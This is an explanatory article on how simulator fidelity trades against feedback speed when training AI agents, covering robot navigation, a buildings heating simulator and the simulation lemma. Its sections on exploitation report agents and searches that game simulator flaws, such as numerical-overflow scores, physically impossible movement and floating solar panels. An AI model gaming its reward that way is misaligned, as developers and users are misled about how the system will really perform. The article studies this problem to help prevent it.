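# Fidelity versus feedback speed in simulators used to train AI systems

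## What do fidelity and feedback speed mean in a simulator?

A simulator is a program or model that takes an agent's action and returns what would happen next, sometimes with a reward. Developers use simulators to train and test AI systems on tasks where real practice is slow, expensive or dangerous. No simulator reproduces everything, and its speed depends largely on what its builders leave out.

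In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) built two programs that simulate a four-legged robot crossing an unfamiliar office. One computes the forces between the robot's feet and the floor, and the torque at each joint, 240 times per simulated second. The other does not model the legs. It uses the speed and direction the agent has commanded to calculate where the robot's body would be one second later, and moves it there unless a wall or a sofa is in the way. Only the detailed program can represent a robot that slips or lags behind its commands. But the crude one does a single simple calculation in place of 240 complex ones, so the agent gets far more practice from the same computers in the same number of days.

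The detailed program has higher fidelity, meaning its responses match the real system's more closely. The crude one has higher feedback speed, meaning the agent gets more feedback per unit of time or money.

### The training loop

Both programs fit into the same loop. At each step the simulator holds a state, which for the robot includes its position and the layout of the rooms. The agent receives an observation of that state, here a depth image and the direction of the goal. Its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) for choosing actions, turns the observation into an action such as "forward at half a metre per second". The simulator's transition model then computes the next state, and a reward function turns the outcome into a number. Truong and colleagues, for instance, penalised walking backwards, which tends to cause collisions. The loop repeats until the robot arrives or runs out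 of steps. One complete attempt, recorded as a sequence of actions and responses, is called a rollout. Reinforcement learning runs many rollouts and makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward.

A rollout's return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. J(π) is the average return of a policy π. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines a policy's performance gap as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the absolute difference between its average return in simulation and in reality. Roboticists more often call this the sim-to-real gap. It depends on both the policy and the simulator. A simulator with a serious flaw may show a small gap for a policy that never runs into the flaw, and a large one for a policy that has learned to exploit it. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues therefore do not think a simulator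 has to copy reality exactly, since a policy that tolerates the differences can still transfer.

Reward models and verifiers also give an agent feedback, but without simulating anything. A reward model is a trained model that scores an agent's output or rollout without carrying out the task. A verifier is anything that judges whether a result is correct, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a trained model.

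### Kinds of fidelity

A claim about fidelity means little without a stated measure. Aljalbout and colleagues call it a common misconception that the difference between simulation and reality is a single thing, and their list of the sources of that difference runs to several pages.

Many items on that list concern physical dynamics. Simulators usually treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid and reduce the contact between two surfaces to a few points or springs. They rarely model the battery, although a drop in its voltage weakens every motor. They also approximate time by advancing in discrete steps, and smaller steps generally give more accurate motion but require more computation.

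Sensor appearance is a separate problem. A simulated camera may lack lens flare, and a simulated depth sensor may have simple random noise, while a real one loses whole patches at the edges of objects. A simulator can also produce realistic images with inaccurate physics. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) warns of simulated robot data that is "visually plausible but dynamically inconsistent" with real execution, because the simulator took coarse time steps or simplified contact to save computation. Truong and colleagues' crude program deliberately combines detailed 3D scans of real interiors with almost no physics of motion.

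Even within physics, a simulator can model some things well and others badly. Antonova and Cruciani (2017), in *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, wanted a Baxter robot to swivel a tool in its gripper to a chosen angle. Baxter is a fairly cheap robot that responds late and imprecisely to commands. They trained a policy in V-REP, a general-purpose simulator with relatively high fidelity but an oversimplified model of how commands take effect. On the real robot, that policy swung the tool in random directions and dropped it. They also wrote a simple simulator with basic equations for the arm and for friction, and added random delays of up to 10% to the arm and finger movements. The policy trained in this simulator succeeded in about 93% of trials with the tool it had trained for and about 83% with a second tool. The two simulators differed in more than the delays, so the experiment does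 not prove that the delays made the difference, but it does show that a simulator's general reputation for fidelity does not guarantee that a policy trained in it will work on a real robot.

For an agent that works on a computer, a faithful simulator matches the responses of real software, such as the output of a command, an error message, or the web page that appears after a click. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the environments that developers build for such agents. It describes methods for checking that an environment is correct as well established, but the evaluation of fidelity as understudied.

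Many of these agents also deal with people, so the simulator has to imitate human behaviour. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well simulators do this. They had 451 people play the customer in a customer-service test where a language model normally plays that part, then ran 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated customers tended to be wordy, cooperative and forthcoming. By a word-matching measure, 49% of turns were polite when GPT-4o played the customer, compared with 15% when people did. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulated customer.

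The same study includes an example of uneven fidelity. Each simulated customer also rated the agent afterwards. Of the 16 simulators in the main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's, but its conversational style was the furthest from theirs.

The reward can also be wrong, even when everything else in the simulator is right. The customer-service test gives a reward of 1 if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with reward 0 to be successes, and 33% of those with reward 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Later audits found faults in the test's tasks, which may explain some of this disagreement but hardly all of it. In robotics, the problem is often that the reward uses information available only in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a simulated reward may depend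 on exact collision data that the real robot cannot obtain.

### Kinds of speed

The simplest measure of speed is steps per second, which varies widely between simulators. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) reports about two steps per second for training in BeamNG, a detailed driving simulator, and about 6,000 in a simulator with a distilled model of vehicle motion that needs much less computation. Training for 150 million steps took roughly seven hours in the faster simulator and would take more than two years at two steps per second.

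A simulator can run many steps per second and still take a long time to produce any single result. Modern robot simulators run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, which multiplies the number of steps but doesn't make any one rollout finish sooner. Some real systems have delays that no amount of hardware will shorten. In clinical trials, for example, collecting data easily takes months (Nan Jiang, *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, 2025).

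The cost of each rollout depends partly on the simulator's speed. Truong and colleagues gave each policy eight graphics processors for three days, or 576 processor-hours. With a fixed budget like that, a slower simulator produces fewer rollouts, and each one costs more. The developer also spends time building the simulator, but only once, before the first rollout. That time matters little for a robot that a factory produces by the thousand, but it can be the deciding factor for an office building, which exists in a single copy.

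### A simulated office building

*The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for training agents to run heating and cooling systems. The agent sets the temperature of the hot water and the supply air, and its reward combines occupants' comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions. Each step simulates five minutes. In the paper's example, an agent needs 500,000 steps, which would take nearly five years in a real building. To finish in three days, the simulator must compute each step in about half a second.

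The team charts the trade-off with fidelity on one axis, expressed as 1 minus a normalised error between simulation and reality, and training steps per second on the other. They argue for low-to-medium fidelity at medium-to-high speed, and they count the time it takes to set up a new building as part of speed. They object to highly detailed building simulators partly because of this setup time. Such simulators need facts about walls and materials that nobody may know for an old building, and guessing them reduces the accuracy that the detail was meant to provide.

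Their own simulator divides each floor into a grid of cells. For every cell it balances the heat that flows in from the four neighbours and from the heating system against the change in the cell's temperature:

Q_ext + Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃ + Q₄ = M c ΔT/Δt

Here Q_ext is the heat from the system, Q₁ to Q₄ are the heat flows from neighbouring cells, M is the cell's mass, c is its heat capacity, and ΔT is the change in temperature over a time step Δt. The simulator treats floors and ceilings as perfectly insulated and imitates moving air by shuffling it at random within a zone. One technician, working from floor plans, set up the simulator for a two-storey building with 173 devices in under three hours.

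Calibrating the simulator against recorded data makes up for some of its crudeness. The team starts the simulator from temperatures recorded in the real building, replays the commands sent to the real heating system, and measures the error as the average absolute difference between real and simulated temperatures across all zones and time steps. An optimiser ran for seven days on 200 processors and tried 4,000 settings of the physical constants to reduce this error on two days of data from July 2023. On the following day's data, which the optimiser had not used, the calibrated simulator's average error over 24 hours was 0.56 °C, compared with 1.62 °C without calibration.

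The half-degree figure is a narrow measure because it covers only temperature on one summer day, while two of the three parts of the reward depend on energy use. The reward also measures comfort by temperature alone, and the number of people in each room comes from an invented random model because the team had no occupancy data. During calibration, the optimiser settled on a rate of heat exchange with the outside air that was too high for the weather, probably to make up for radiation, which the simulator left out. Even if these two errors cancel on a July day, they may not in January.

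A deeper problem with replaying recorded commands is that an agent in training will try other ones. The same paper tests two neural networks that learned a building's behaviour from its data. One of them, a standard type called an LSTM, predicted that extra cooling would make the room warmer. An agent trained on it would learn to use cooling to heat a room. The other network had a built-in constraint that forced the response in the right direction. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that fidelity in reinforcement learning is measured by how well policies trained in the simulator perform in the real world, whereas supervised learning measures it by predictive accuracy on a fixed dataset. Real-world performance is the more relevant test, but it is also more expensive because the policies have to be run outside the simulator.

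Greater fidelity reliably means less speed only once a simulator's code is already efficient. Ham, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tensorized Radiative Heat Transfer for a Scalable and Calibrated Building Energy Simulator*, added sunlight and the missing radiation to the buildings simulator, and wrote the physics as operations on whole grids, which suit a graphics processor. On a small test building, each step took 0.30 seconds, compared with 1.27 seconds for a program that solved the same equations cell by cell, and the results agreed to at least five significant figures. They have yet to test whether the added physics produces better policies. Similarly, the two simulators Truong and colleagues used, Habitat and iGibson, share a physics engine, yet Habitat runs about 1,200% faster.

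The 2025 paper on the buildings simulator reports no results from policies running in real buildings, and refers readers to the project's website for information on initial live trials. In the simulator, a trained agent beat the building's existing controls by 8% on the combined reward over two simulated days. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a contest in which policies are tested on unseen simulated buildings for 30 days (8,640 steps) at a time. The organisers plan to try the winning entries in real buildings after the contest ends.

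### Two jobs for a simulator

How much evidence from the real system matters depends on what the simulator is for. Jiang came to this point after a collaborator misunderstood his suggestion that a project on wireless networks should begin by building a simulator. The collaborator objected that modelling the reflections of radio beams would be a huge research project in itself. The collaborator was thinking of what Jiang calls a "digital twin", a near replica of the real system used to train an agent whose policy then goes straight into service. Jiang wanted only a "vibe simulator", a simple sandbox for finding out whether the training method works at all. The developers discard the policy trained in this sandbox and then run the method on data from the real network.

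A simulator of the second kind needs far less fidelity because no real system depends on its numbers. It has to capture the essential dynamics and little more. A method that can't learn in this easier version of the task is very unlikely to learn the real one, though succeeding in the simulator doesn't guarantee that it will. Jiang notes that his students often need weeks or months to get a first working version of a standard algorithm on a new problem, and it is much better to do that work in a simulator than on a live network.

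The rough simulator does, however, have to be stricter than the replica about what developers can do in it. If they can only watch and record the real system, the sandbox must impose the same limit, or they will approve a method that nobody can use. A digital twin is built to get around such limits. Jiang uses this distinction to explain an old dispute over Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge by repeatedly resetting the game to earlier positions. Resetting is legitimate if the policy will be learned in an accurate simulator, but it is useless as preparation for learning in a world that can't be reset.

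Jiang's description of the first role may be too strict. Antonova and Cruciani moved a policy straight from a simple simulator onto a real robot, and Truong and colleagues did the same from the simulator that didn't model legs. Neither simulator was a near replica, but each was accurate enough in the respects its policy relied on. That requirement is weaker, though harder to check in advance.

The buildings simulator serves both roles. Its makers say it helped them design the reward function, model different algorithms and test the whole system from end to end. An error of half a degree is harmless for that work. They also say the simulator is accurate enough to train a better controller for a real building, but the 8% gain they report was measured in the simulator, not in a real building.

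## How do a simulator's errors reach the agent trained in it?

The buildings simulator's predictions have a half-degree error, but a building's owner cares more about how much worse the heating will run if an agent learns from them. During training, the agent receives only returns and cannot observe the simulator's errors. Training favours the policy with the highest returns, so an error does damage by making a worse policy look better than a good one. A theorem called the simulation lemma bounds the damage an error of a given size can do.

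### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), a paper on exploration, where an agent builds a model of its surroundings from experience and has to plan with it while the model is still imperfect.

The lemma concerns a policy's value, which is the total discounted reward it earns on average from a given state. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. So no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. This number is also called the effective horizon, because it is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks.

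The L1 norm measures the error in the transition model by adding up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next state. If a robot really grips a cup 80% of the time and drops it 20% of the time, but the simulator uses 79.5% and 20.5%, the L1 error is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. The simulator has assigned half a percent of the probability to the wrong outcome. Kearns and Singh originally limited the error in each probability separately, and later researchers limited the L1 error instead.

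Assume that the L1 error is at most ε_T in every state, whatever the policy does there, and that the reward is never wrong by more than ε_R. The proof starts from the Bellman equation, by which a state's value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Write R for the rewards under the policy, P for its transition probabilities and V for its values, with hats for the simulator's versions. Then V = R + γPV in reality and V̂ = R̂ + γP̂V̂ in the simulator. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives:

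V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

Let D be the largest value error in any state. Each part of the right-hand side has a limit:

- R − R̂ is at most ε_R, by assumption.
- γP̂(V − V̂) is at most γD, because an average of errors cannot exceed the largest of them.
- γ(P − P̂)V is at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every value leaves this part unchanged. If the constant is the midpoint of the possible range, no value is then further than 1/(2(1 − γ)) from zero.

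So D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the limit on value error from transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon. A wrong transition can spoil every step that follows it. With a perfect reward, a discount of 0.99 and an L1 transition error of 0.01, the value error is at most 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, out of a possible 100. A reward error of 0.01 would add at most 1. At a discount of 0.9, where the agent looks about 10 steps ahead, the same transition error causes a value error of at most 0.45 out of 10.

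These figures are for a single policy that runs in both worlds. Training is riskier because it picks the policy with the highest simulated value. A simulator that misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step may undervalue the best policy by 49.5 points and overvalue a bad one by 49.5. The chosen policy can therefore be worse than the best one by twice the value error, or 99 points out of 100.

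### Why the bound is a poor forecast

Some of the pessimism comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that it lets the simulator misplace a fresh ε_T of probability at every step, as if there were always more left to misplace. With an L1 error of 0.03 the limit comes to 148.5, which is more than the total value available. They instead track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap. At least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ of the probability is still in the right place after t steps, and this leads to a tighter limit:

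D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the example, the bound is about 33.1 instead of 49.5. It can't be tightened without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches it. In reality, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the simulator, it has a 0.5% chance per step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. The real value is 100 and the simulated value is 66.9, a difference of 33.1.

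Few practical tasks are like that, because the errors would all have to push in the same direction, and each would have to do the most damage possible and be irreversible. A reasonable heating policy, for example, turns the heat up when a room gets cold and down when it gets warm, both in the simulator and in the building, so a wrong prediction at ten o'clock may hardly matter by noon.

The lemma also uses the worst error in any state, including states that no sensible policy would visit. The same survey gives a second version that averages the error over data collected by a particular policy. This average is closer to what developers can measure, but it covers only the states that policy visited.

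A more basic difficulty for physics simulators is that the L1 norm ignores how far apart two states are. If a deterministic simulator places a robot one millimetre from where it will really be, the predicted and actual outcomes do not overlap, so the L1 error is 2, the largest possible. An error of a kilometre would give the same value. By this measure, nearly every robot simulator has the maximum error, including the one Truong and colleagues used to train a working robot without simulating its legs.

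The lemma is still useful for showing that long horizons and compounding mistakes make errors dangerous, but it greatly overestimates the harm to expect from a particular simulator's errors. The average error measured on recorded data can greatly underestimate that harm.

### Why training finds the errors

A policy's simulated return is its real return plus an error. Choosing the policy with the highest simulated return therefore favours policies with large positive errors as well as policies that are really good. Suppose 1,000 policies would each earn 50 in reality, and the simulator's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest-scoring one will score about 66 in the simulator, so a developer who selects it will overestimate its real return by about 16, even though the average error across all the policies is zero.

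Reinforcement learning searches for good policies much more efficiently than drawing them at random. If the simulator makes the return from some state too high, training makes actions that lead there more likely, so the policy visits the state more often and the error makes up a growing part of the return. If the simulator makes the return too low, the policy learns to avoid the state, and the developer may never discover that the simulator was wrong or that a better policy was available.

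A test of a simulator should look for transitions that a policy could exploit, not just check that predictions on ordinary data are plausible. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* turns this into a two-player game. One player chooses a policy that maximizes the gap between real and simulated value, and the other adjusts the simulator to close the gap.

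*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it reverses the order of some pair of policies, so that π is better than π′ in reality but worse in the simulator. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, it shows that a simulator is exploitable unless it ranks every policy exactly as reality does, leaving aside trivial cases in which all policies are equally good. Exploitability is therefore practically unavoidable in these tasks, even with a very accurate simulator. The result holds whenever the agent can make small adjustments to its policy in any direction, even if it considers only policies that are close to the best.

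Accuracy does limit how bad the reversals can be. Let δ be half the largest L1 error, and let ε be the margin a designer will tolerate: reality may prefer one policy and the simulator the other, but not both by more than ε. The paper derives a "safe horizon", the longest effective horizon at which this is guaranteed:

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For the L1 error of 0.01 used above, δ is 0.005. A designer who tolerates a margin of 1 point can look about 15 steps ahead. At an effective horizon of 100, the guarantee rules out only reversals of more than 33.1 points, the same figure as Lobel and Parr's. This bound also relies on the L1 norm and describes the worst case, not a typical simulator.

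*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and can serve as a simulator for training walking policies. Singh rebuilt the network and trained it on the only recording its developers had released. The recording contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls, so the network had no basis for predicting one. Policies trained inside the rebuilt networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes there, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a separate physics model of the robot. They had reached states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those visited by the original developers' policy.

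A simulator's short-range predictions can improve while the policies trained in it get worse. Singh took the developers' own trained network, which does produce walking policies, and fine-tuned 18 copies of it on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them, including the three with the lowest one-step error, produced policies that failed. The audit covers one robot with one gait, the final test was itself a simulation, and all 18 copies come from the same network, so the proportion of failures may not carry over to other systems.

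### Exploits on record

Researchers described exploited simulators long before anyone proved theorems about them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many such anecdotes from people who work with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and randomly alter the best-scoring candidates. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator calculated motion with a simple method that worked well at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors at high ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which gave them free energy and let them swim at impossible speeds. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and sometimes came out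 as zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking coarser time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells. The coarse steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back out, and the creatures moved quickly across the floor by vibrating in and out of it. The shortcut was harmless for the bodies its designers had in mind, but evolution could change the number of cells, and therefore how coarse the physics was.

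The same thing happens with reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to that collection, retells an experiment in which teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers found that they could climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let an agent move itself whether or not it was touching the ground. The hiders learned to remove ramps from the game by pushing them through the outer wall at just the right angle.

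Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, looked for arrangements of solar panels that catch more sun over a day than a flat panel does. A language model wrote and revised programs that generate such structures, and an optics simulator calculated how much energy each would collect. The search soon found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but their panels hovered in mid-air because the simulator did not model gravity. The team added a check that every panel connects to the ground through its neighbours, and ran the search again. It then produced slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator's ray tracer failed to register such narrow gaps, so light passed through solid material and several panels collected the same sunlight. After further repairs, the best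 design collected 2.9% more energy than a human design with the same panel area.

Learned simulators have no code for a developer to inspect, and their errors tend to occur in situations the training data didn't cover. Dharna and colleagues include a 2018 example in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent was supposed to dodge fireballs, but it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and put out fireballs as they began to form, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber had also given the agent access to the network's internal state, which made the network easier to manipulate.

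Developers can correct a learned simulator by retraining it on cases where the agent exploited its errors. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained to move a cube with a robot arm inside a learned model, which sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm after a missed grasp. The researchers ran the planner in the actual task, recorded its failures, retrained the model on them and retrained the planner. On the harder goals, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one learned model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The researchers do not explain when exploitation will recur.

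Collections of anecdotes can't show how common exploitation is. Lehman and colleagues, for example, chose the most striking of 90 submissions. The exploits people notice are also likely to be the absurd ones. A hovering solar panel is obvious in a picture, but a heating policy that relies on a slightly wrong rate of heat loss would look normal until the energy bill arrived.

### Errors that do no harm

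Many errors never affect the policy at all. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors a planner can ignore. To evaluate a policy, a planner repeatedly calculates this quantity for each state:

average of [reward + γ × v(next state)]

Here v is the planner's current estimate of each state's value. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and set of estimates v, if this calculation always gives the same answer in both. Their predictions about what happens next may be completely different, as long as the predicted outcomes are worth the same on average. A planner that relies only on these calculations will choose the same actions with either model.

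Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it reaches one of two storerooms with equal probability, each worth 10 points. If it turns right, it has a 75% chance of reaching a charging dock worth 12 points and a 25% chance of falling down a staircase, worth 0 points. Turning right is worth 9 points on average, so the robot should turn left.

- *A harmless error.* The simulator always sends the robot to the first storeroom when it turns left. The L1 error is 1, half the maximum, but turning left is still worth 10.
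- *A harmful error.* The simulator puts the chance of reaching the dock at 85%. The L1 error is only 0.2, but turning right now appears to be worth 10.2. The robot turns right and loses a point on average.

Value equivalence is stricter than this choice requires. A simulator that added 5 points to both options would not be value equivalent to reality, but the robot would still turn left. A model may be wrong about everything that does not change which action is best.

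But whether an error is harmless depends on the task. If the robot's next job is to fetch a parcel from the second storeroom, the two rooms no longer have the same value and the error becomes serious. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and value estimates grow, fewer models remain equivalent to reality, until only the perfect model is left. A simulator for one job can therefore leave out far more than one for many jobs.

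Developers usually train a model to fit the recorded transitions as closely as possible, whether or not the details matter. Grimm and colleagues compared that method with training for value equivalence on three small problems: navigating four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They restricted the models' capacity, trained a policy in each model and then ran the policies in the real task. The value-equivalent models generally produced better policies, and on the first two problems the advantage was greatest when capacity was most restricted. A fast simulator is similarly limited because it can't represent everything. The researchers also suggest that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model. That model is trained to predict quantities such as values and doesn't have to reproduce the board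 or the screen.

A developer has to know in advance which policies and values will come up during training, which is difficult. Sims's method of calculating motion was good enough for the swimming he expected, but it failed for a kind of movement he had not thought of. The search favored that movement because the error raised its score.

### Bias against practice

Errors are only half of the trade. An agent in a perfect but slow simulator may end up with a poor policy simply because it has had too little practice. A simple model shows how the two compare. Let the loss, meaning how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, be

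loss = bias + 10/√n

where n is the number of practice episodes and the bias is the part of the loss that comes from the simulator's errors. The square root is the usual rate at which random error shrinks as data accumulates, and the 10 is arbitrary.

In the time a slow, unbiased simulator takes to run n episodes, one that is ten times faster but has a bias of 0.05 runs 10n.

| Episodes in the slow simulator | Episodes in the fast simulator | Loss, slow | Loss, fast |
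|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.316 | 0.150 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| 18,700 | 187,000 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

Training in the fast simulator gives better results until the developer can run about 18,700 episodes in the slow one. Beyond that point, more episodes in the fast simulator help little, because the loss of an agent trained in it can never drop below 0.05.

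Reducing the bias moves the crossing point much more than adding speed does. If the fast simulator ran 100 times faster than the slow one instead of 10 times, the crossing point would move from 18,700 episodes to 32,400, and even infinite speed would move it only to 40,000. Halving the bias to 0.025 while keeping the tenfold speed advantage would move it to about 74,800.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the bias stays constant. If the policy gradually learns to exploit the simulator's errors, the bias grows with practice, and a long run in the fast simulator can produce a worse policy than a short one. The model also omits the plateaus and sudden jumps in real learning curves, the slow simulator's own bias, and the possibility that a simplified task takes more or fewer episodes to learn. It doesn't allow for using both simulators, for instance by starting in the fast one and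 finishing in the slow one.

### A test with a truckload of parcels

*Task-Informed Fidelity Management for Speeding Up Robotics Simulation* (Tallavajhula, Kim and colleagues, 2019) provides a small real comparison. The robot unloads parcels from a truck, either by picking them from a stack with an arm that carries 45 suction plungers or by sweeping them off the floor with a scoop. The full-fidelity simulator computes the physics of every plunger and parcel all the time, and one test load has 491 parcels.

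The reduced version switches off the plungers except when the robot is about to pick something. It also freezes parcels that are more than a metre outside a box drawn around the robot. At regular intervals, it unfreezes them all so that an unstable stack can collapse. Its main error is missing the small shifts at the back of the load when the robot pushes on the front. The team also tried margins of half a metre and one centimetre. Smaller margins made the simulation faster but tended to make it less accurate, although on two of the three test loads even the one-centimetre margin kept the unloading rate within 10% of the full-fidelity figure.

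The team then trained a simple classifier to decide whether the robot should pick or sweep. To label each training example, they ran both actions from the same starting point and recorded which one unloaded more parcels.

| Simulator | Training time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced fidelity | 1 hour | 0.68 |
| Full fidelity | 1 hour | 0.59 |
| Full fidelity | 2 hours | 0.70 |

With one hour available, the cruder simulator was clearly better because it had produced more examples. The table also allows a rough estimate of the bias from its simplifications. If the cruder simulator ran about twice as fast, one hour of it yielded about as much data as two hours of full fidelity, and the simplifications account for the remaining difference of 0.02. The second hour of full-fidelity data improved the result by 0.11, so on these figures, having too little data did over five times as much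 harm as the simplifications.

The estimate is uncertain because each accuracy is a single figure, and the team's simulations varied widely between identical runs. The team did no two-hour run at reduced fidelity, so the point at which full fidelity would give better accuracy is unknown. The test examples also came from a simulated truck. Finally, a classifier trained on a fixed set of labelled examples can't learn to exploit the simulator's errors by choosing what it encounters, so a constant bias does less harm here than it usually would.

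Another experiment in the same study comes closer to reinforcement learning. A planner spent five hours searching for good sequences of actions in each version of the simulator, and the team then ran those sequences at full fidelity. The sequences found at reduced fidelity unloaded parcels about 1.5 times as fast as those found at full fidelity. The planner could have exploited a flaw in the simulator, which the full-fidelity run would probably have exposed, but it had little to exploit because the simplifications applied to parcels the robot couldn't reach and to plungers that weren't touching anything.

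## When does a cruder simulator train a better robot?

The parcel-unloading team simplified only the things their robot couldn't touch. Truong and colleagues went much further and left the robot's legs out of the simulation, yet the policy they trained that way beat the ones trained with simulated legs, even on a real robot. Their experiment strongly supports crude simulation, but part of the advantage came from circumstances that many other robots don't share.

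### Navigation without legs

In Truong and colleagues' task, a robot must reach a goal up to 30 metres away in a building it has no map of. Once per second, the policy sets the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds. A separate walking controller moves the legs, so a simulator can leave them out.

The team trained policies for three four-legged robots: Unitree's A1 and AlienGo, and Boston Dynamics' Spot. They trained in both simulators, Habitat and iGibson, with simple motion and with full physics in each, and repeated every training run with three random seeds. They tested the policies on 1,100 episodes in 110 scanned interiors not used in training.

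The policies trained with simple motion usually did better than those trained with full physics, even when the test used full physics. For the A1, a policy trained with simple motion in iGibson reached the goal in 62.1% of full-physics episodes, compared with 24.2% for one trained with iGibson's full physics. The gap was smaller in Habitat, which is much faster. There the team trained one A1 policy with simple motion for three days, or about 500 million steps, and another with full physics for seven days, or about 50 million steps. Under full physics, the policy trained with simple motion succeeded 12 percentage points more often.

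The real-world test took place in the lobby of an office building, among sofas, tables and bookshelves. For each training method, Spot attempted five routes with each of three policies, a total of 15 runs.

| Training | Reached the goal | Path efficiency | Commands per run | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full physics, Habitat | 40% | 28.2% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Full physics, iGibson | about 67% | 46.6% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
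| Simple motion, Habitat | 100% | 82.7% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Simple motion with measured noise, Habitat | 100% | 88.8% | 22.7 | 2.8 |

Path efficiency compares the shortest possible route with the one the robot took, and counts a failed run as zero. A near-collision means Spot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. Spot's built-in avoidance system activated at 10 centimetres, so the team could count mistakes without breaking anything.

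### More practice, or wrong physics?

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. The policies trained with simple motion had about ten times as much practice, and the others had adapted to inaccurate physics. Faster computers would close the gap in practice but would not correct the physics.

The learning curves support the first explanation, but the team says it trained both policies to convergence (until they had more or less stopped improving). If the full-physics policy had levelled off after 50 million steps, more practice would not have helped it much. Practice alone doesn't easily explain the results on the real robot either. iGibson is so much slower than Habitat that its full-physics policies had presumably practised least. They still reached the goal in 10 of 15 runs, against 6 of 15 for Habitat's, though a difference that small may well be luck.

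The evidence for wrong physics comes from moving policies between simulators. An A1 policy trained in Habitat's full physics succeeded in 49.8% of episodes there but only 22.3% in iGibson's, although both simulators use the same physics engine. The gap widened from 7.8 points after 12 million steps of training to 27.2 points after 50 million, as overfitting would predict, but for the other two robots the gap rose and fell. A widening gap is also ambiguous, because a policy that rarely succeeds in any simulator can't show a large drop between them, so the gap can grow simply because the policy improves.

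The walking controller probably caused much of the problem. Boston Dynamics doesn't publish Spot's controller, so the simulated legs ran on a different one, which followed commands rather poorly on AlienGo and Spot. It could become unstable at high speeds, and the policies trained with it learned to move slowly. The real Spot is stable at those speeds. The full-physics simulator therefore modeled in detail a robot that walked differently from the real one, and the extra detail taught the policies habits that hurt their performance on the real robot.

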